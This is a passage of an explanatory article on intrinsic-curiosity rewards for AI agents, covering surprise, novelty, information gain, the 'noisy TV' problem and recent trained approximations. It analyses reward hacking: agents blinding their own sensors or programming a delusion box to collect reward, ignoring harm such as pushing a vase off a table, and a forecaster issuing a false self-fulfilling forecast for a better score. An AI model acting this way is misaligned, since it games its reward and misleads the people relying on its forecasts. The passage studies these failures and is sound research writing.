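Surprise and novelty lead to different behaviour. A random disk leads to any of about 50 images, so it gives about 5.6 bits of surprise even after a thousand clicks. Novelty depends on where the agent has spent its time. If it has seen each random image on 1% of its steps and each path image on 5%, the random images are more novel, at 6.6 bits compared with 4.3. But if it stays in the random region long enough, the path images become rarer, and an agent that seeks novelty returns to them. Information gain fades as the agent learns where the disks lead, so an agent that seeks it should eventually lose interest in the region.

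The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model best predicted the choices of most participants, and the information gain model came second. In simulations, the fitted novelty model also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of people's behaviour. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The other curiosity models also reproduced some of the broad patterns, so the evidence for novelty is its overall fit more than any single result.

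The models had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say they can't be confident that the novelty model describes how people think. They also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of steps, interpreting the high counts as inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If these people were instead absorbed by the random region, excluding them understates its attraction and exaggerates the difference between the groups.

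The random region was also more interesting than static, because people chose when to move on and each click showed them a picture. The researchers compare this to switching channels or scrolling through social media. The study suggests that people can be drawn to randomness when it keeps offering them something they have rarely seen, but it doesn't show that they would watch television static.

### Is this wireheading?

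An agent watching a television showing static hasn't interfered with its sensors or its reward calculation, both of which work correctly, and its observations come from the outside world. On this reading, it resembles the program that raced its boat in circles. The designer wanted knowledge but measured it by surprise, and a better measure would fix the problem.

Orseau's remark about self-delusion supports the other reading. The agent's reward depends on its observations, and it has found a source of observations that gives it a high reward forever without teaching it anything. An agent that watches static is as useless to its designer as one that has covered its own camera, because neither will find out what is in the next room.

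Strictly speaking, an agent wireheads only if it takes control of its reward or of the observations that determine it, and watching a television in the room does neither. The agent still counts as engaged, but only in the very weak sense that what it sees depends on the world. The "done" action in the grid world is much closer to wireheading, since it let the agent overwrite half of its own view with noise.

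Orseau thought knowledge can't be faked because an agent already knows whatever it plants in its environment. Random numbers are an exception, since the agent can know the program that generates them without knowing what the program will output. Ring and Orseau's delusion box applies a fixed function to each observation, so it can't produce randomness of its own. If it could, the surprise-seeking agent would fill its view with random noise, and Statement 4 would be false.

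## Rewarding information gain

The surprise-seeking agent gets stuck in front of static because it is rewarded for everything it fails to predict, including what nobody could have predicted. Orseau et al. designed an agent that is rewarded only for what it learns about which environment it is in. This information-seeking agent is known as KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

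The agent has a list of candidate environments, some of which may be random, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* defines the utility of an observation as the entropy of these probabilities before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. If ten candidates are equally likely, the entropy is 3.32 bits. An observation that rules out five of them and leaves the rest equally likely reduces the entropy to 2.32 bits, so its utility is 1 bit.

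### Separating ignorance from noise

To choose an action, the agent has to estimate how much it will learn. Each candidate makes a forecast of the next observation, and the agent's own forecast is the average of these, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. The agent then calculates how far each candidate's forecast diverges from its own:

divergence = sum over observations *o* of ν(*o*) × log₂(ν(*o*)/ξ(*o*))

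Here ν(*o*) and ξ(*o*) are the probabilities that the candidate and the agent, respectively, assign to *o*. The expected information gain is the average divergence, again weighted by the candidates' probabilities. If all the candidates make the same forecast, the gain is zero, so the agent has no reason to look.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms, so the average splits into two parts:

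expected information gain = entropy of the agent's forecast − average entropy of the candidates' forecasts

The entropy of the agent's forecast is its expected surprise. Expected information gain is this entropy minus the surprise that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which candidate was true. In a deterministic environment no surprise would remain, so expected surprise and expected information gain are equal, as in the earlier example of two buttons that turn on a light.

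In a stochastic environment they can differ completely. Suppose the agent has two equally likely candidates, A and B, and can do one of four things:

| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Surprise left if the agent knew the environment | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a tile that shows one of 16 signals at random in both A and B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Run a test that shows 0 in A and 1 in B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
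| Run a similar test that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Toss a coin that is fair in A and two-headed in B | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The Shannon agent would watch the tile forever, while the information-seeking agent would run the reliable test once and then have nothing left to learn.

An observation that looks like noise can be informative when combined with another. Suppose two screens each show 0 or 1 at random, but they always match in environment A and always differ in environment B. Either screen alone carries 1 bit of surprise but no information about which environment the agent is in, while the two together reveal it. An agent that looks only one observation ahead would have no reason to check either screen. Leike and Hutter define the agent's value as the information it expects to gain over its whole remaining lifetime, so their agent would check both.

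### Learning that makes the agent less certain

A single observation can have negative utility. In the earlier example, the agent is 90% sure the door is locked and consults a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If "locked" and "unlocked" are the two candidate environments, a "locked" reading reduces the entropy by 0.29 bits, but an "unlocked" reading increases it by 0.42. On average, the agent gains 0.10 bits. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* scales its planner as if the utility were never negative, which isn't quite right.

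*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) instead scores an observation by the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, which is never negative. The "locked" reading then scores 0.06 bits and the "unlocked" reading 0.24, and the average is again 0.10. An agent that plans by expected values will choose the same actions under either version.

The versions differ in how much reward the agent can collect. Reductions in entropy add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, so their total can't exceed the initial entropy. Divergences have no such limit if the agent's beliefs keep swinging back and forth. For example, suppose the agent thinks that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, but the coin is actually fair. The tosses will favour one candidate for a while and then the other, without ever settling on either. The divergence version rewards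 the agent for every swing. Both versions give it a reason to keep watching, because whenever it is undecided it expects to learn 0.03 bits from the next toss.

### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

The theorems about this agent assume that the true environment is one of the candidates, and the coin example violates that assumption. Orseau et al. allow any countable list of candidates and any prior over it, but they concentrate on the list of every stochastic environment that a program can compute, with a prior based on the one AIXI uses. They prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, that it doesn't mistake noise for information, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

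A reward-maximising agent generally doesn't learn about actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent, with the same kind of prior, learns the value of its own policy but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently. If one lever gives high reward, the agent may never find out what the lever beside it does.

For an information-seeking agent, the neglected lever is attractive as long as two plausible candidates disagree about it. The agent may have something more informative to do first. But if its prior has finite entropy, it can expect to learn only a finite amount in total, so the more informative options eventually run out. Either it pulls the lever, or something else it observes brings the candidates into agreement. (This is a sketch of why the result is plausible, not the published proof.)

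An agent can know what every available action would do without knowing everything about the world. If a door has locked permanently behind the agent, hypotheses that differ only about the room behind it make identical predictions about everything the agent can still do, so the agent has no way to choose between them.

The agent can recognise noise only if its candidates include random environments. Otherwise it would watch static just as the surprise-seeking agent does. Even with random candidates, it may take a while to stop watching. Suppose it gives a fair coin a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among 2^20 deterministic candidates, one for each pattern of the first 20 tosses. Each of those tosses carries 1 bit of surprise, of which half a bit would remain on average if the agent knew the environment. The other half is information gain, so the agent earns 10 bits over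 the 20 tosses, however they fall. It has then ruled out about a million patterns, but if the coin is fair, it can't predict the next toss any better than before.

### Three agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* compares the information-seeking agent with the Square and Shannon agents in simulated 10 × 10 mazes. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and could sense only whether each neighbouring square was a wall. One square contained a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. Before each action, the agent sampled 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times and measured the fraction of the maze that the agent visited.

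The agents were given two kinds of model. In the simpler one, an agent already knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. The dispenser could be in any of 100 squares, so the agent had at most 6.6 bits to learn. Once an agent found the dispenser, the irregular payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, and the Square and Shannon agents stayed there to watch them. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and moved at random, which is why it visited slightly more of the maze than the others.

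In the richer model, an agent was also uncertain about the layout and about how often each dispenser would dispense reward. All three agents explored more, and the information-seeking agent now led considerably. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. The reward-maximising agents in the same paper effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

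The accompanying software includes a more direct test, in which one square near a corner shows random observations. The surprise-seeking agents get stuck at this square, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores the rest of the maze.

These results agree with the theory, but the mazes were small and the agents started with a suitable type of model. The fraction of squares visited is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since an agent can raise it by wandering. Looking only six steps ahead is a severe limit for an agent that is supposed to plan a lifetime of research, but according to the paper, longer horizons would have required too much computation.

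If the ideal agent's candidates include every computable environment, no computer can run the agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best one, but only in the limit. The program eventually stops revising its answer, but it cannot detect which revision is the last.

### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent's expected information gain about its environment can't exceed the entropy of its prior over environments. If the prior has 20 bits of entropy, the agent can expect to gain at most 20 bits over its whole life, whether the environments are deterministic or stochastic. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* expresses the value of a plan as the mutual information between the environment and the observations that the plan would produce. Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about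 another on average, and it can't exceed the entropy of either.

The agent's incentive to explore therefore fades. With 20 bits to learn, it can expect at most 2,000 steps on which the expected gain is 0.01 bits or more. If moving carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 bits per step and standing still carries none, the agent will eventually stop moving.

The information-seeking agent loses interest even when the world keeps changing. Once it knows that a bit flips with probability 0.1 per step, it has no reason to keep checking the bit, unlike an agent rewarded for knowing the bit's current value. Another look would carry 0.47 bits of surprise but reveal nothing new about which environment the agent is in. It would also study the weather only until it had the right statistical model. Orseau et al. reward the agent for learning the rules of the environment, so the present state of the world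 matters to it only as evidence about those rules.

Some priors have infinite entropy, so they set no limit on the total information gain. Suppose programs of length *n* have a combined probability proportional to 1/*n*², and each program has a probability of roughly 2^−*n*. Identifying a program of length *n* then takes about *n* bits, so the entropy is proportional to the sum of *n* × 1/*n*², or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. A prior that weights programs by their length, as AIXI's does, can have this problem. The reduction in entropy would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

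Leike and Hutter's definition avoids this difficulty. It uses divergences instead of subtracting one entropy from another, and it assumes a finite lifetime and a finite number of possible observations. An agent that receives one of 16 observations at each step can't learn more than 4 bits per step, or 4,000 bits in 1,000 steps, however uncertain it is. This limit keeps the agent's value finite, but doesn't show that a longer-lived agent would lose interest.

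Even when learning has no limit, it can become very slow. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent expects to learn 0.28 bits from the first toss, 1.2 bits from the first ten, 2.7 from the first 100 and 6.0 from the first 10,000. The total keeps growing, but doubling the number of tosses eventually adds only about half a bit. The maze agent had a similar reason to revisit squares, because it kept gaining a little information as it refined its estimates of how often they would give a reward.

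### Can the agent fake knowledge?

Orseau thought that knowledge can't be faked because an agent already knows whatever it plants in its environment. There is a simple argument that a delusion box can't help an ideal agent. The agent could make the box's changes to the original observation in its head, so it could learn at least as much about the world with the box off. This follows from a standard result in information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. The agent might learn something about the box by trying it, but only until it knows how the box works.

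A box that generates random noise doesn't change this, because an information-seeking agent that already knows how the box behaves would learn nothing from the noise. The argument holds in both deterministic and stochastic environments. As with the surprise-seeking agent in a deterministic environment, the incentive to leave the box off disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn.

To keep the agent engaged, the designer might also reward information about the current state of the world, such as the value of the flipping bit. The agent could then earn reward by creating uncertainty and removing it, for example by repeatedly shuffling a pack of cards face down and turning them over. A well-shuffled pack can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, so each look would provide about 226 bits. The designer could penalize the agent for the uncertainty it creates, but would then need to distinguish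 this from uncertainty that arises anyway.

KL-KSA earns nothing from the cards if it already knows how shuffling works. The same feature of the reward explains why it loses interest in the weather. (The card example is not in the literature on this agent, but it follows from the definitions.)

The argument about the delusion box assumes an agent that instantly sees every consequence of what it knows. A real agent has limited time and memory, so it can set itself puzzles it hasn't solved. For example, it could program the box to show the digits of π, starting from the trillionth, without knowing what those digits are. If it treated the ten possible values of the next digit as equally likely, it would record 3.32 bits of information each time a digit appeared. An ideal agent would record none, because it could already work out every digit.

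Orseau's reason fails here, as it did for random numbers, but it is less clear whether this counts as faking. The agent does learn true facts about π. That might satisfy a designer who wanted mathematics, but not one who wanted the agent to explore a building, because the digits would never reveal what was in the next room. Such puzzles are also endless, so a bounded agent could stay interested in them forever while ignoring the outside world, even if that world was simple and deterministic.

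### Traps and dangerous experiments

An information-seeking agent has a reason to avoid a trap where it would learn nothing more, and that reason is stronger the more it still has to learn elsewhere. Suppose a lever either opens a new wing of a building or destroys the agent, with equal probability. The agent can find out which only by pulling the lever, and finding out is worth 1 bit. The new wing contains 10 bits of information and the rest of the building contains 20.

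If the agent pulls the lever immediately, it gains that 1 bit and has an even chance of collecting the other 30, for an expected total of 16. If it never pulls the lever, it gets 20. It does best by exploring the rest of the building first and pulling the lever last, for an expected total of 20 + 1 + 5 = 26. The agent therefore postpones the risk, but eventually takes an even chance of destroying itself.

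A guarantee that the agent avoids traps gives little protection against a trap it isn't sure about. Even when the agent knows about a trap, it has no reason to avoid it once there is nothing left to learn outside, because entering and staying out are then both worth zero. In the simpler model, the simulated agent moved at random when it reached this point. An agent that moved at random near a cliff would eventually fall off. A small remaining doubt about the environment would give it only a slight reason to step back.

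A short horizon makes the agent more reckless. Suppose it looks five steps ahead and expects to gain 0.1 bits per step by exploring safely. It then expects to lose at most 0.5 bits if it is destroyed, so it would pull the lever immediately for 1 bit, even if it could have discovered thousands of bits later.

BayesExp, an agent devised by Tor Lattimore and described by Leike and Hutter, follows an information-seeking policy for a while whenever it expects to gain more information than a certain threshold. Otherwise, it pursues reward. The threshold gradually shrinks to zero. If the agent discounts future rewards in a suitable way, the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero in every computable stochastic environment.

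To have a guarantee that covers so many environments, an agent can't permanently give up on any action. However badly an action has turned out so far, some environment fits the whole history and makes that action the best choice from now on, so the agent has to keep testing it. If each test carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tests and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Over an unlimited number of tests, its destruction is certain. If the risk instead faded quickly enough, the agent could survive.

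An agent can be destroyed and still satisfy the guarantee, because the definition compares it with the best policy available from its current situation, and in an inescapable trap every policy does equally well. The optimality result for knowledge-seeking agents has the same limitation, since even the best policy learns nothing in a trap.

A pure information-seeking agent is more careful than this in one respect, because it weighs what an experiment would teach it against what it could no longer learn if the experiment destroyed it. If it has 20 bits left to discover elsewhere, a 1% risk of destruction reduces its expected information gain by 0.2 bits. It would accept that risk for an experiment that yields 0.5 bits but not for one that yields 0.1. As it learned more about the rest of the world, it would have less left to discover, and experiments it had previously rejected would become worthwhile.

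This caution applies only to harm that affects the agent's own learning. In the maze, the information-seeking agent ignored the 10-point reward penalty for bumping into a wall, just as it ignored the dispenser. It would protect a library that it hadn't read, but would have no reason to do so after memorising the contents. If it was unsure whether a vase would survive a fall, it could gain up to 1 bit of information by pushing the vase off the table.

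## Approximating information gain in trained systems

An ideal information-seeking agent updates the probabilities of many candidate environments after every observation. An ordinary neural network has one set of weights and makes one prediction, with no record of which other environments would fit the evidence. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that computing exact information gain requires Bayesian inference over a space of possible environments, which is generally intractable.

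A programmer can give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value, and measure how far an observation shifts those distributions. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) explains that such networks take a lot of computation to run. Training on a batch also gives one figure for the whole batch, which doesn't show which observations were informative. Most systems therefore reward something easier to measure: the fall in prediction error, the disagreement between several models, or the prediction error minus an estimate of the noise.

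### Three rooms

Suppose an agent can look into three rooms, each of which shows it a number. In the first room, the number never changes and the agent already knows it. In the second, the number follows a rule that the agent can learn, and each visit halves its error. In the third, the number is random with a variance of 12, so the agent can only predict the average of the numbers it has seen there. If it has already looked into the random room once, these are its expected squared errors over four more visits to each room:

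| Room | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random | 24 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

The error in the random room falls slightly as the agent's estimate of the average improves, but it never falls below 12.

An agent rewarded for accuracy would stay in the predictable room. The other rewards give that room nothing, and compare the remaining two like this:

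| Reward | Learnable room | Random room | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, visits 1 to 4 | 32, 16, 8, 4 | 24, 18, 16, 15 | Learnable at first, then random |
| Fall in error since the last visit, visits 2 to 4 | 16, 8, 4 | 6, 2, 1 | Learnable |
| Disagreement between models, visits 1 to 4 | 32, 16, 8, 4 | 12, 6, 4, 3 | Learnable |
| Error minus the true noise, visits 1 to 4 | 32, 16, 8, 4 | 12, 6, 4, 3 | Learnable |

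Disagreement here is the variance of the models' predictions. The table's values assume that each model learned from its own observations and that the models' errors in the learnable room average to zero. The last two rows match because, when the models are right on average, their squared error equals their disagreement plus the noise.

### Learning progress

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces two of these rewards to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One reward is the prediction error itself, and the other is learning progress, the amount by which the error falls as the model trains. Pure noise should earn no reward for learning progress once the model knows the noise's average, because more training can't reduce the error.

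*Curiosity Cabinet*, a small public demonstration, tests both rewards in three simulated rooms much like these. Over 60 runs, an agent rewarded for prediction error spent 90% of the middle half of training in the random room. An agent rewarded for learning progress spent 32% there, 33% in the learnable room and 35% in the predictable one. The second agent didn't get stuck in the random room, but it divided its time about as evenly as an agent choosing rooms at random.

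How the agent measures the fall in error matters a great deal. The cheapest method is to train the model on an observation and then test it again on the same observation. But this makes noise look learnable, because training moves the prediction towards whatever number just appeared. In the example, the agent's expected error on the first random number falls from 24 to 6 after it has added that number to its average. This earns 18, while the learnable room earns 16. On the fourth visit, the random room earns 5.4 and the learnable room only 2, so this version of learning progress favours the random room every time. (The calculation is not from the literature, but it follows from the definition.)

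Elmoznino and colleagues prove a related result for an ideal Bayesian predictor in settings where earlier results don't affect later ones. If the reward is how much better the predictor predicts an observation after learning from it, the reward overestimates information gain on average. The excess disappears only as the predictor becomes certain which environment it is in.

Testing on a new observation avoids this problem but doesn't solve slow learning. If the error in the learnable room went 32, 31, 30, 29, the agent would earn 1 per visit, which is less than it earns on its third visit to the random room. A difficult subject can therefore look less rewarding than noise until the agent has studied it long enough to improve.

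The agent can also be rewarded twice for the same progress if it forgets. Training a network in one room may make it worse at predicting another, because it uses the same weights for both. If the error in the learnable room rises from 4 back to 32 while the agent is elsewhere, the agent can return and be rewarded for the whole improvement again. The reward covers only the current observation, so forgetting isn't penalized. An ideal Bayesian agent can't be rewarded twice this way because it never forgets.

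### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of data. The agent's reward is the variance of their predictions. Models that have seen enough noise all predict its average, so their disagreement vanishes even though each still makes large errors.

The models may need many visits to a random room before their disagreement becomes small. By the fifth visit in the example, disagreement is 2 in the learnable room and 2.4 in the random one, so the agent switches to the random room. The switch is partly justified, since the models still don't know the average of the random numbers exactly. But if the random room showed 1,000 such numbers at once, disagreement there would be 1,000 times as large. The models would have to see the room 375 times before their disagreement fell to 32, the learnable room's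 starting level.

Models in an ensemble can also agree too soon. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, used an ensemble that predicted future returns instead of observations. Its members trained towards shared targets and became so alike that their disagreement was only about 10^−7, useless as a sign of the agent's uncertainty. Furutanpey and Dustdar instead calculated the reward from how often the agent had tried each action in each situation.

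Counting has its own problem with noise if the agent counts raw observations. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a display of random digits and colours. They prove that over 64 or more steps, an agent that maximises one standard count-based reward always keeps the display on, which gives it more varied observations. The agent would still notice if the alarm rang, but while the alarm stayed silent, the agent couldn't be sure whether it would ever ring.

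### Subtracting the noise

The remaining approach is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and reward only the rest. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* did this with a network that predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error. If the estimate is right, the agent gets no reward for noise once the model has learned the noise's average.

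The noise estimate is unreliable when the agent learns slowly. If its errors so far were 32, 31 and 30, the estimate would be about 31, and the agent would receive no reward in a room where it could eventually have learned everything. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps receiving reward from noise.

Furutanpey and Dustdar deliberately subtract more than the noise. Their target is information gain minus a penalty proportional to the noise. While the agent has much to learn, information gain dominates and it explores. Once it has learned how its surroundings work, only the penalty remains, and the agent looks for the calmest place it can find. They present this as an advantage, because one reward produces both curiosity and the avoidance of surprise. However, such an agent would end up with the same reason as a surprise-minimising agent to program a delusion box to show a blank picture.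 (They don't discuss the delusion box.)

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang started from a more ambitious version of learning progress, which sums the fall in error over every observation the agent has made so far. With no discounting, nearly all the terms in the total cancel, and each visit contributes the error at the time of that visit minus the error on the same observation at the end of training. The agent can't know its final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

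1. The main model predicts an observation, and the program records the error.
2. The main model trains on the observation.
3. The critic trains to predict the error that remains.
4. The reward is the error from step 1 minus the critic's new estimate.

For noise, the remaining error stays high, so the critic's estimate rises until the reward is close to zero. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which should be easier than predicting it.

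They tested this in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started beside the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The test measured the main model's average error on the left half, where lower is better. These are averages over five runs:

| Reward | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in learnable half |
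|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic using a table of past errors | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic using a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise level supplied | 1.74 | 95.3% |

RND rewards the agent for inputs on which one network hasn't yet learned to predict the output of a second, fixed network. When the input was the agent's position, this reward favoured unfamiliar cells. With pixels as input, the noise attracted the agent and the final error was 6.84.

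One-step learning progress did worse than random movement. It tests the model on the observation the model has just learned from, so it has the flaw in the example. Random movement was also unusually effective here because nothing blocked the way into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang expect random movement to do much worse in a maze.

Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the errors. The agent that sought out rarely visited cells spent more of its late training there than the random agent did, yet its error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its visits to noisy cells, but the random agent made more of these visits in late training. The order of the visits may also have mattered, since every cell trained the same network.

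The noise in this test was also unusually easy to subtract. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every random pixel, it is wrong by exactly 0.5 on each, so the total error is always √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The critic came within 5% of this figure by step 400. With most kinds of noise, the error would vary, and Bhaskara and Wang's practice of replacing negative rewards with zero could then become a problem. If the errors were 6 and 8 equally often, subtracting 7 would give rewards of −1 and 1, which average zero. Replacing the −1 with 0 raises the average to 0.5, and the agent would again have a reason to watch the noise.

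Their formula doesn't prevent an agent from profiting by forgetting either. Suppose one visit reduces the error in a room from 32 to 0, but the agent forgets the room while it is elsewhere and relearns it on a second visit. Both visits began with an error of 32, and the final error is 0, so the agent earns 64 for learning the same thing twice. The full sum does deduct 32 when the agent forgets. But the room is in the agent's history twice by the time it relearns, so relearning earns 64. (Bhaskara and Wang don't consider this case.)

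The comparison was meant to test only rewards that need a single model of the environment, so it left out ensembles. The results therefore don't show whether a critic works better than ensemble disagreement.

### Monitoring progress with a second network

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared learning progress with an ensemble. Their method, LPM, updates its main model at intervals, and a second network learns to predict how large the previous version's error would have been. The reward is the logarithm of the old error, as predicted by the second network, minus the logarithm of the current model's error on a new observation. This reward averages zero for noise that the model can't learn.

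Using logarithms makes the reward depend on the proportional improvement. In the three-room example, the agent would earn 0.69 for each visit to the learnable room, and 0.29, 0.12 and 0.06 for visits to the random room. But if the error kept halving, the agent would still earn 0.69 per visit long after the remaining error had become negligible.

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Under their assumptions, which include noise with a simple bell-shaped distribution, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They don't prove that a more informative observation always earns a higher reward.

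The first experiment compared the rewards on images of handwritten digits, where one image always led to itself and another led to a random digit. The LPM reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtraction method took about 400 steps and temporarily gave more reward for the random digits than for the repeated image.

LPM and the other methods each ran ten times per setting in a simulated 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. When one wall showed random pixels, LPM visited the most places, 1,434 on average. It also came first, with 1,340, when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from previously visited states did slightly better than LPM, visiting 1,276 places to LPM's 1,269 or so.

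Another task used a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. This is the percentage of possible states that some of the agents reached, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without the extra control | With it |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
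| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble is uncertain because its results with the extra control had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Without that control, the ensemble was clearly better. LPM's main advantage over an ensemble may be that it needs only two networks.

### Noise that lasts

Elmoznino and colleagues avoided retraining a model at every step by using a sequence model that adapts its predictions to the observations in its input. They measured the value of an observation by comparing the model's predictions of later observations with and without that observation in the input.

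The tests of this reward covered three tasks, including the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a secret sequence of colours and learns how many it got right. In a noisy version, one colour produced unreliable answers. Rewarding surprise worked nearly as well as training on the task itself when there was no noise, but it did worse than random guessing in the noisy version. Both learning-progress rewards still worked well with noise.

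In these tasks, the result of one action doesn't depend on earlier results. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that their reward can otherwise pay for more than information about the environment, because one observation can help predict the next without revealing any general rule. Suppose a screen shows 1,000 random pixels and holds each picture for two steps. Seeing a new picture makes the next frame completely predictable, so it earns 1,000 bits, although the agent learns nothing about how the screen works. This reward ignores static that changes at every step but would still attract an agent to a slower kind. (The screen is not their example.)

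Separating noise from ignorance may matter less in environments without a strong source of noise. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) gave the same type of agent 24 different rewards, including prediction error and ensemble disagreement, and tested how well it could use what it had learned on tasks it hadn't practised. Disagreement was among the best rewards in a set of simulated robot tasks. Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools. Neither environment had an added source of noise like the television.

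### Taking over the sensors

Two of Hou and colleagues' tests come closer to testing for wireheading than experiments that only add a source of noise, since watching a noisy television isn't strictly wireheading. In these two tests, an action replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The agent rewarded for prediction error reached 91% of the car's possible states without this action and only 13% with it, which suggests that it spent much of its time blinding itself. The LPM agent largely avoided this. But the agents couldn't choose what replaced their observations, and a reward for learning progress should ignore random numbers anyway.

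An agent with full control of its observations could show itself patterns it can learn. For example, it could program a delusion box to show one pattern until its network learned it, then a second pattern until that overwrote the first in the network's weights, then the first again. The agent would be rewarded for learning progress in every round without observing the outside world. Subtracting noise wouldn't help, because the patterns needn't be random. An ideal information-seeking agent would get no reward from this, because it would know what its own program was going to show.

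No published experiment seems to have let a curious agent write its own observations. In *AIXIjs*, the tile that changes the agent's sensors also sets the agent's reward to a huge number, so it tests a reward-maximising agent. The agents that Metoyer trained could reset their artificial needs but couldn't write their own observations. A test with the two patterns would have to vary the size of the network, since a network large enough to remember both would have nothing to relearn.

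## Predictions that change what they predict

An agent that can't rewrite its own observations may still be able to make them more predictable if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast that a bank is about to fail. Customers who believe the forecast withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely.

A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees honesty only if the report has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy made this condition explicit in 1956, when he assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever asks for the forecast.)

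### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose that when an agent forecasts probability *r* for an event, the event's actual chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6*r*. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance it produces. Here the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

As before, the expected Brier penalty is the entropy plus the squared gap between the forecast and the actual chance:

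| Forecast | Actual chance | Entropy | Squared gap | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. An agent that forecasts 1 is wrong about the chance, but its forecast makes the event more predictable, which outweighs the penalty for the error. Forecasting 0 scores equally well, so the agent has no preference about whether the event happens.

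When the forecast has less influence on the chance, honesty can be the best choice. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.4*r*, forecasting 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.25 and forecasting 1 would have a penalty of 0.30. But honesty is best here only because the self-consistent forecast is one half, where a small change in the chance hardly affects the entropy. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.56 + 0.2*r*. The self-consistent forecast is then 0.7, with a penalty of 0.210, but forecasting 0.77 raises the chance to 0.71 and lowers the penalty to 0.207.

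A small exaggeration lowers the total penalty because the amount it adds grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the chance, while the amount it removes grows in proportion to the change in the chance. For example, moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the chance to 0.702. The gap of 0.008 adds about 0.00006 to the penalty, but the fall in entropy subtracts about 0.0008.

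### How general the problem is

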